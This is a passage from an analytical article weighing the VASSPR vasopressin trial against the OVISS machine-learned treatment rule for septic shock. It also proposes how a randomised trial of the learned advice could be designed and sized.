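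Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion that the patient may not need. Cost is also a concern with the learned rule, because it would have given vasopressin to far more patients than doctors did.

The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a modest effect. The researchers had planned for 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. They assumed that the strategy would make no difference to the 30% of patients who never reached 0.1, so mortality among the other 70% would have had to fall from 40% to about 32%. Earlier trials of vasopressin suggested a much smaller effect.

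The trial ended up with nearly twice as many patients. If about a third of them died, as the researchers expected, the 95% interval extends roughly 3 percentage points either side of the observed difference, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points.

That is still not quite enough to detect an effect as large as OVISS implies. If starting earlier lowered mortality by five percentage points among patients who reached 0.1, mortality across all patients would fall by about 3.5 points, and the trial would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The chance would be lower if doctors often ignored the assigned threshold. If treatment differed between the two groups by only half as much as planned, the expected difference in mortality would be less than two points, which the trial would probably have missed.

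### What the result means for the learned rule

The two studies used doses that are easy to put on one scale.

| Point at which vasopressin starts | Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|
| VASSPR, lower threshold | 0.1 |
| Learned rule in OVISS (median) | 0.20 |
| 2026 guideline panel (median) | 0.3 |
| Clinicians in OVISS (median) | 0.37 |
| VASSPR, higher threshold | 0.4 |

The two VASSPR thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4, lie on either side of both OVISS medians, 0.20 and 0.37. If an earlier start were simply better, moving from 0.4 to 0.1 should help at least as much as moving from 0.37 to 0.20. Like the learned rule, the lower threshold also gives vasopressin to many patients who would otherwise never receive it, since the researchers expected about 70% of patients to reach 0.1. VASSPR is therefore strong evidence against the popular reading of OVISS, such as the CHEST Physician report that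 earlier vasopressin reduced the odds of death by 19%.

It also makes confounding a more likely explanation for the OVISS association. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* reports the same pattern in a meta-analysis of the wider literature. Observational studies linked early vasopressin to lower mortality and about one day less in intensive care, while randomised trials found no significant difference in length of stay. Observational studies that agree with each other but not with the trials may share a bias, and confounding by indication is the obvious candidate.

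In OVISS, matching the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis. In VASSPR, the early group also did no better on the main secondary outcome, the number of days without dialysis. The two measures are not exactly comparable, because deaths also affect VASSPR's, with each counted as −1 day. But if earlier vasopressin halved the need for dialysis, a trial of almost 4,000 patients would probably show some sign of it.

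None of this tests a rule that chooses a different moment for each patient. The learned rule uses 14 variables, and although its median is 0.20, it would start some patients well below that dose and others well above it. If an early start lowered mortality by four percentage points in half of patients and raised it by four in the other half, VASSPR would show no overall difference, but a rule that could tell the two groups apart would save lives.

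A fixed threshold between the two that VASSPR tested could also be better than either. If mortality were 34% when vasopressin starts at 0.1, 31% at 0.2 and 34% at 0.4, the trial would again find no difference. A best dose in the middle is plausible because each drug has its own harms, but a difference of three percentage points over such a small range of doses would be surprising.

The OVISS data offer some support for the idea that there is a best moment to start vasopressin. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, patients did worse when doctors started it even earlier than the rule advised. VASSPR's lower threshold may therefore have been too early for many patients. But doctors who add a second drug before the rule advises it are often responding to a patient who is getting worse quickly, and such patients die more often whatever the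 timing. The OVISS comparison closest to starting early for everyone, a fixed start two hours after the onset of shock, showed no clear benefit or harm.

Some patients may still benefit from the rule, but that has to be shown, because any treatment that fails on average might help some patients and harm others. Since VASSPR, any benefit from the rule would have to come almost entirely from choosing the right patients, which is the part of the rule that depends most on unconfounded data. Before then, supporters could argue that the rule pushed treatment in a generally helpful direction, so even imperfect choices of patient would do some good.

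### The 2026 guidelines

The current Surviving Sepsis guidelines came out in March 2026, before the results of ARISE FLUIDS and VASSPR. They let doctors give fluids liberally or sparingly after the first three hours. They also place more emphasis on tailoring treatment to the patient, according to Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS*. The ARISE FLUIDS trial gives doctors little reason to abandon this flexibility, though the difference in pulmonary oedema is a reason to give less fluid.

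The guidelines set no norepinephrine threshold for adding vasopressin, but 85.1% of the panel's members add it when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising (ICU Management & Practice, 2026). Their median threshold of 0.3 is within the range that VASSPR tested, and the trial's results give no reason to expect better survival with a threshold at either end of that range. A learned rule that started vasopressin at 0.20 would not violate the guidelines, but the extra use of the drug would need to be justified.

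*Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)* describes another trial, which will test a more aggressive approach in patients who need at least 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. It will compare an early combination of several vasopressors with stepwise treatment, in which doctors add vasopressin when norepinephrine is between 0.25 and 0.5 µg/kg/min. A positive result would support the early combination, but would provide little evidence about vasopressin alone or about a rule for choosing patients.

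### Testing the rule on the VASSPR patients

VASSPR data could provide a first randomised test of the learned rule without new patients. The trial's protocol allows other researchers to request de-identified data once the results are out. They could run the rule on each patient's measurements from when the norepinephrine dose first reached 0.1, when the two strategies had barely begun to differ. The rule would sort the patients into those who should start vasopressin at once and those who should wait.

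If the rule can pick the right patients, the lower threshold should reduce deaths among those the rule would treat at once, and have no effect or cause harm among the others. Doctors' reasons for starting the drug would not bias this comparison, because the threshold depended on the month.

The test would detect only a large effect. If 70% of the 3,959 patients reached 0.1, about 2,800 would be eligible. If the rule would treat half of them immediately and mortality were 40%, the confidence interval for the effect of the lower threshold would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points in each half, and about plus or minus 7 points for the difference between the halves. The records would also need to contain all 14 of the rule's variables from the hours before each patient reached 0.1. Even so, the analysis would cost far less than a new trial, and a clear result against the rule would be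 a good reason not to run one.

### A trial of the learned advice

A decisive trial would have to compare survival between patients whose clinicians receive the rule's advice and patients whose clinicians do not. It could enrol adults with septic shock when their norepinephrine dose first reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min, which would exclude the milder cases that the advice would hardly affect. The rule would sometimes have recommended vasopressin before then, but VASSPR gives little reason to start it below that dose.

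The trial needs three arms:

- **Usual care**, in which doctors decide when to start vasopressin and the software shows nothing.
- **A fixed threshold**, with a prompt to start when norepinephrine reaches 0.2.
- **The learned rule**, with a prompt in the same format when the rule recommends starting.

The fixed-threshold arm is needed because a prompt may help simply by making doctors look at the patient again or start treatment earlier. The threshold matches the learned rule's median dose, so a difference between this arm and the learned-rule arm would mostly reflect how well the rule chooses among patients. Without the fixed-threshold arm, the trial could show that the advice works, but not that machine learning was needed to produce it.

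The main outcome should be death from any cause within 28 days, in or out of hospital, as in VASSPR. Staff cannot be blinded to the prompts, but this is unlikely to affect whether a death is counted. Blood pressure and SOFA would be poor main outcomes because vasopressin can improve both without helping the patient survive. The researchers should also record dialysis, cardiogenic shock and damage from poor blood flow to the fingers or gut. They should keep the rule unchanged throughout the trial.

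For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each arm is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two mortality rates. With 40% mortality under usual care, the figure VASSPR's planners used for patients who reach 0.1, the formula gives the following sizes.

| Mortality with the learned rule | Basis for the difference | Patients per arm |
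|---|---|---|
| 35% | The OVISS association, if it were causal | 1,500 |
| 37% | Target for this trial | 4,100 |
| 38% | Pooled trials of this type of drug | 9,300 |
| 38.5% | Half of the target effect | 16,600 |

A fall in mortality from 40% to 37% is a reasonable target, and lies between what OVISS implies and what the pooled trials found. Detecting it would take about 4,100 patients in each of three arms, or about 12,300 in total. If hospitals switched strategy every month, as in VASSPR, the total would rise to about 13,000, because patients treated in the same hospital in the same month tend to have slightly more similar outcomes than other patients. But switching whole hospitals would prevent doctors from applying the rule's advice for one patient to a patient in another arm.

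At VASSPR's rate of enrolment, about 60 similar hospitals could complete the trial in a year and a half. CLOVERS had as many centres, so a trial of this size is ambitious but plausible. The software is not a major obstacle either, because Intermountain already uses the system it built for VASSPR to run other trials.

The greater danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that doctors may not follow the advice. When intensive care doctors reviewed the AI Clinician's advice, it had no influence on 45 of 72 decisions. If doctors in the trial followed the rule in only half of the cases where they would have acted differently, a true benefit of three percentage points would appear as 1.5, and the trial would need four times as many patients. The pilot therefore has to measure how often advice changes treatment before the researchers set the size of the main trial. They could also start with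 hospitals whose doctors agree in advance to follow a prompt unless they record a reason not to.

Comparing the learned rule with the fixed threshold is even harder. If the threshold achieved half of the rule's benefit, the two arms would differ by only 1.5 points, and 4,100 patients in each would probably not be enough to detect the difference. The researchers could limit false positives by testing the rule against usual care first, and against the threshold only if it beats usual care. If the rule beat usual care but not the threshold, hospitals could choose the threshold, which is cheaper to run and easier to check.

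Consent might be harder to arrange for a trial of a learned rule than it was for VASSPR. VASSPR's ethics board allowed researchers to enrol patients without asking them, partly because both thresholds were within the range of normal practice. A learned rule may give advice that few doctors would, so a board could require limits on the rule or consent from relatives. Asking for consent during the first hours of shock would slow enrolment and leave out some of the sickest patients.

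A trial of the AI Clinician would follow the same plan but need more patients. In their registration, its developers estimated a 10% relative reduction in mortality. At the mortality seen in the eRI, detecting that reduction would take about 7,700 patients per arm. Doctors would also receive new advice on two treatments every four hours, instead of a single prompt, so they would have many more chances not to follow it.
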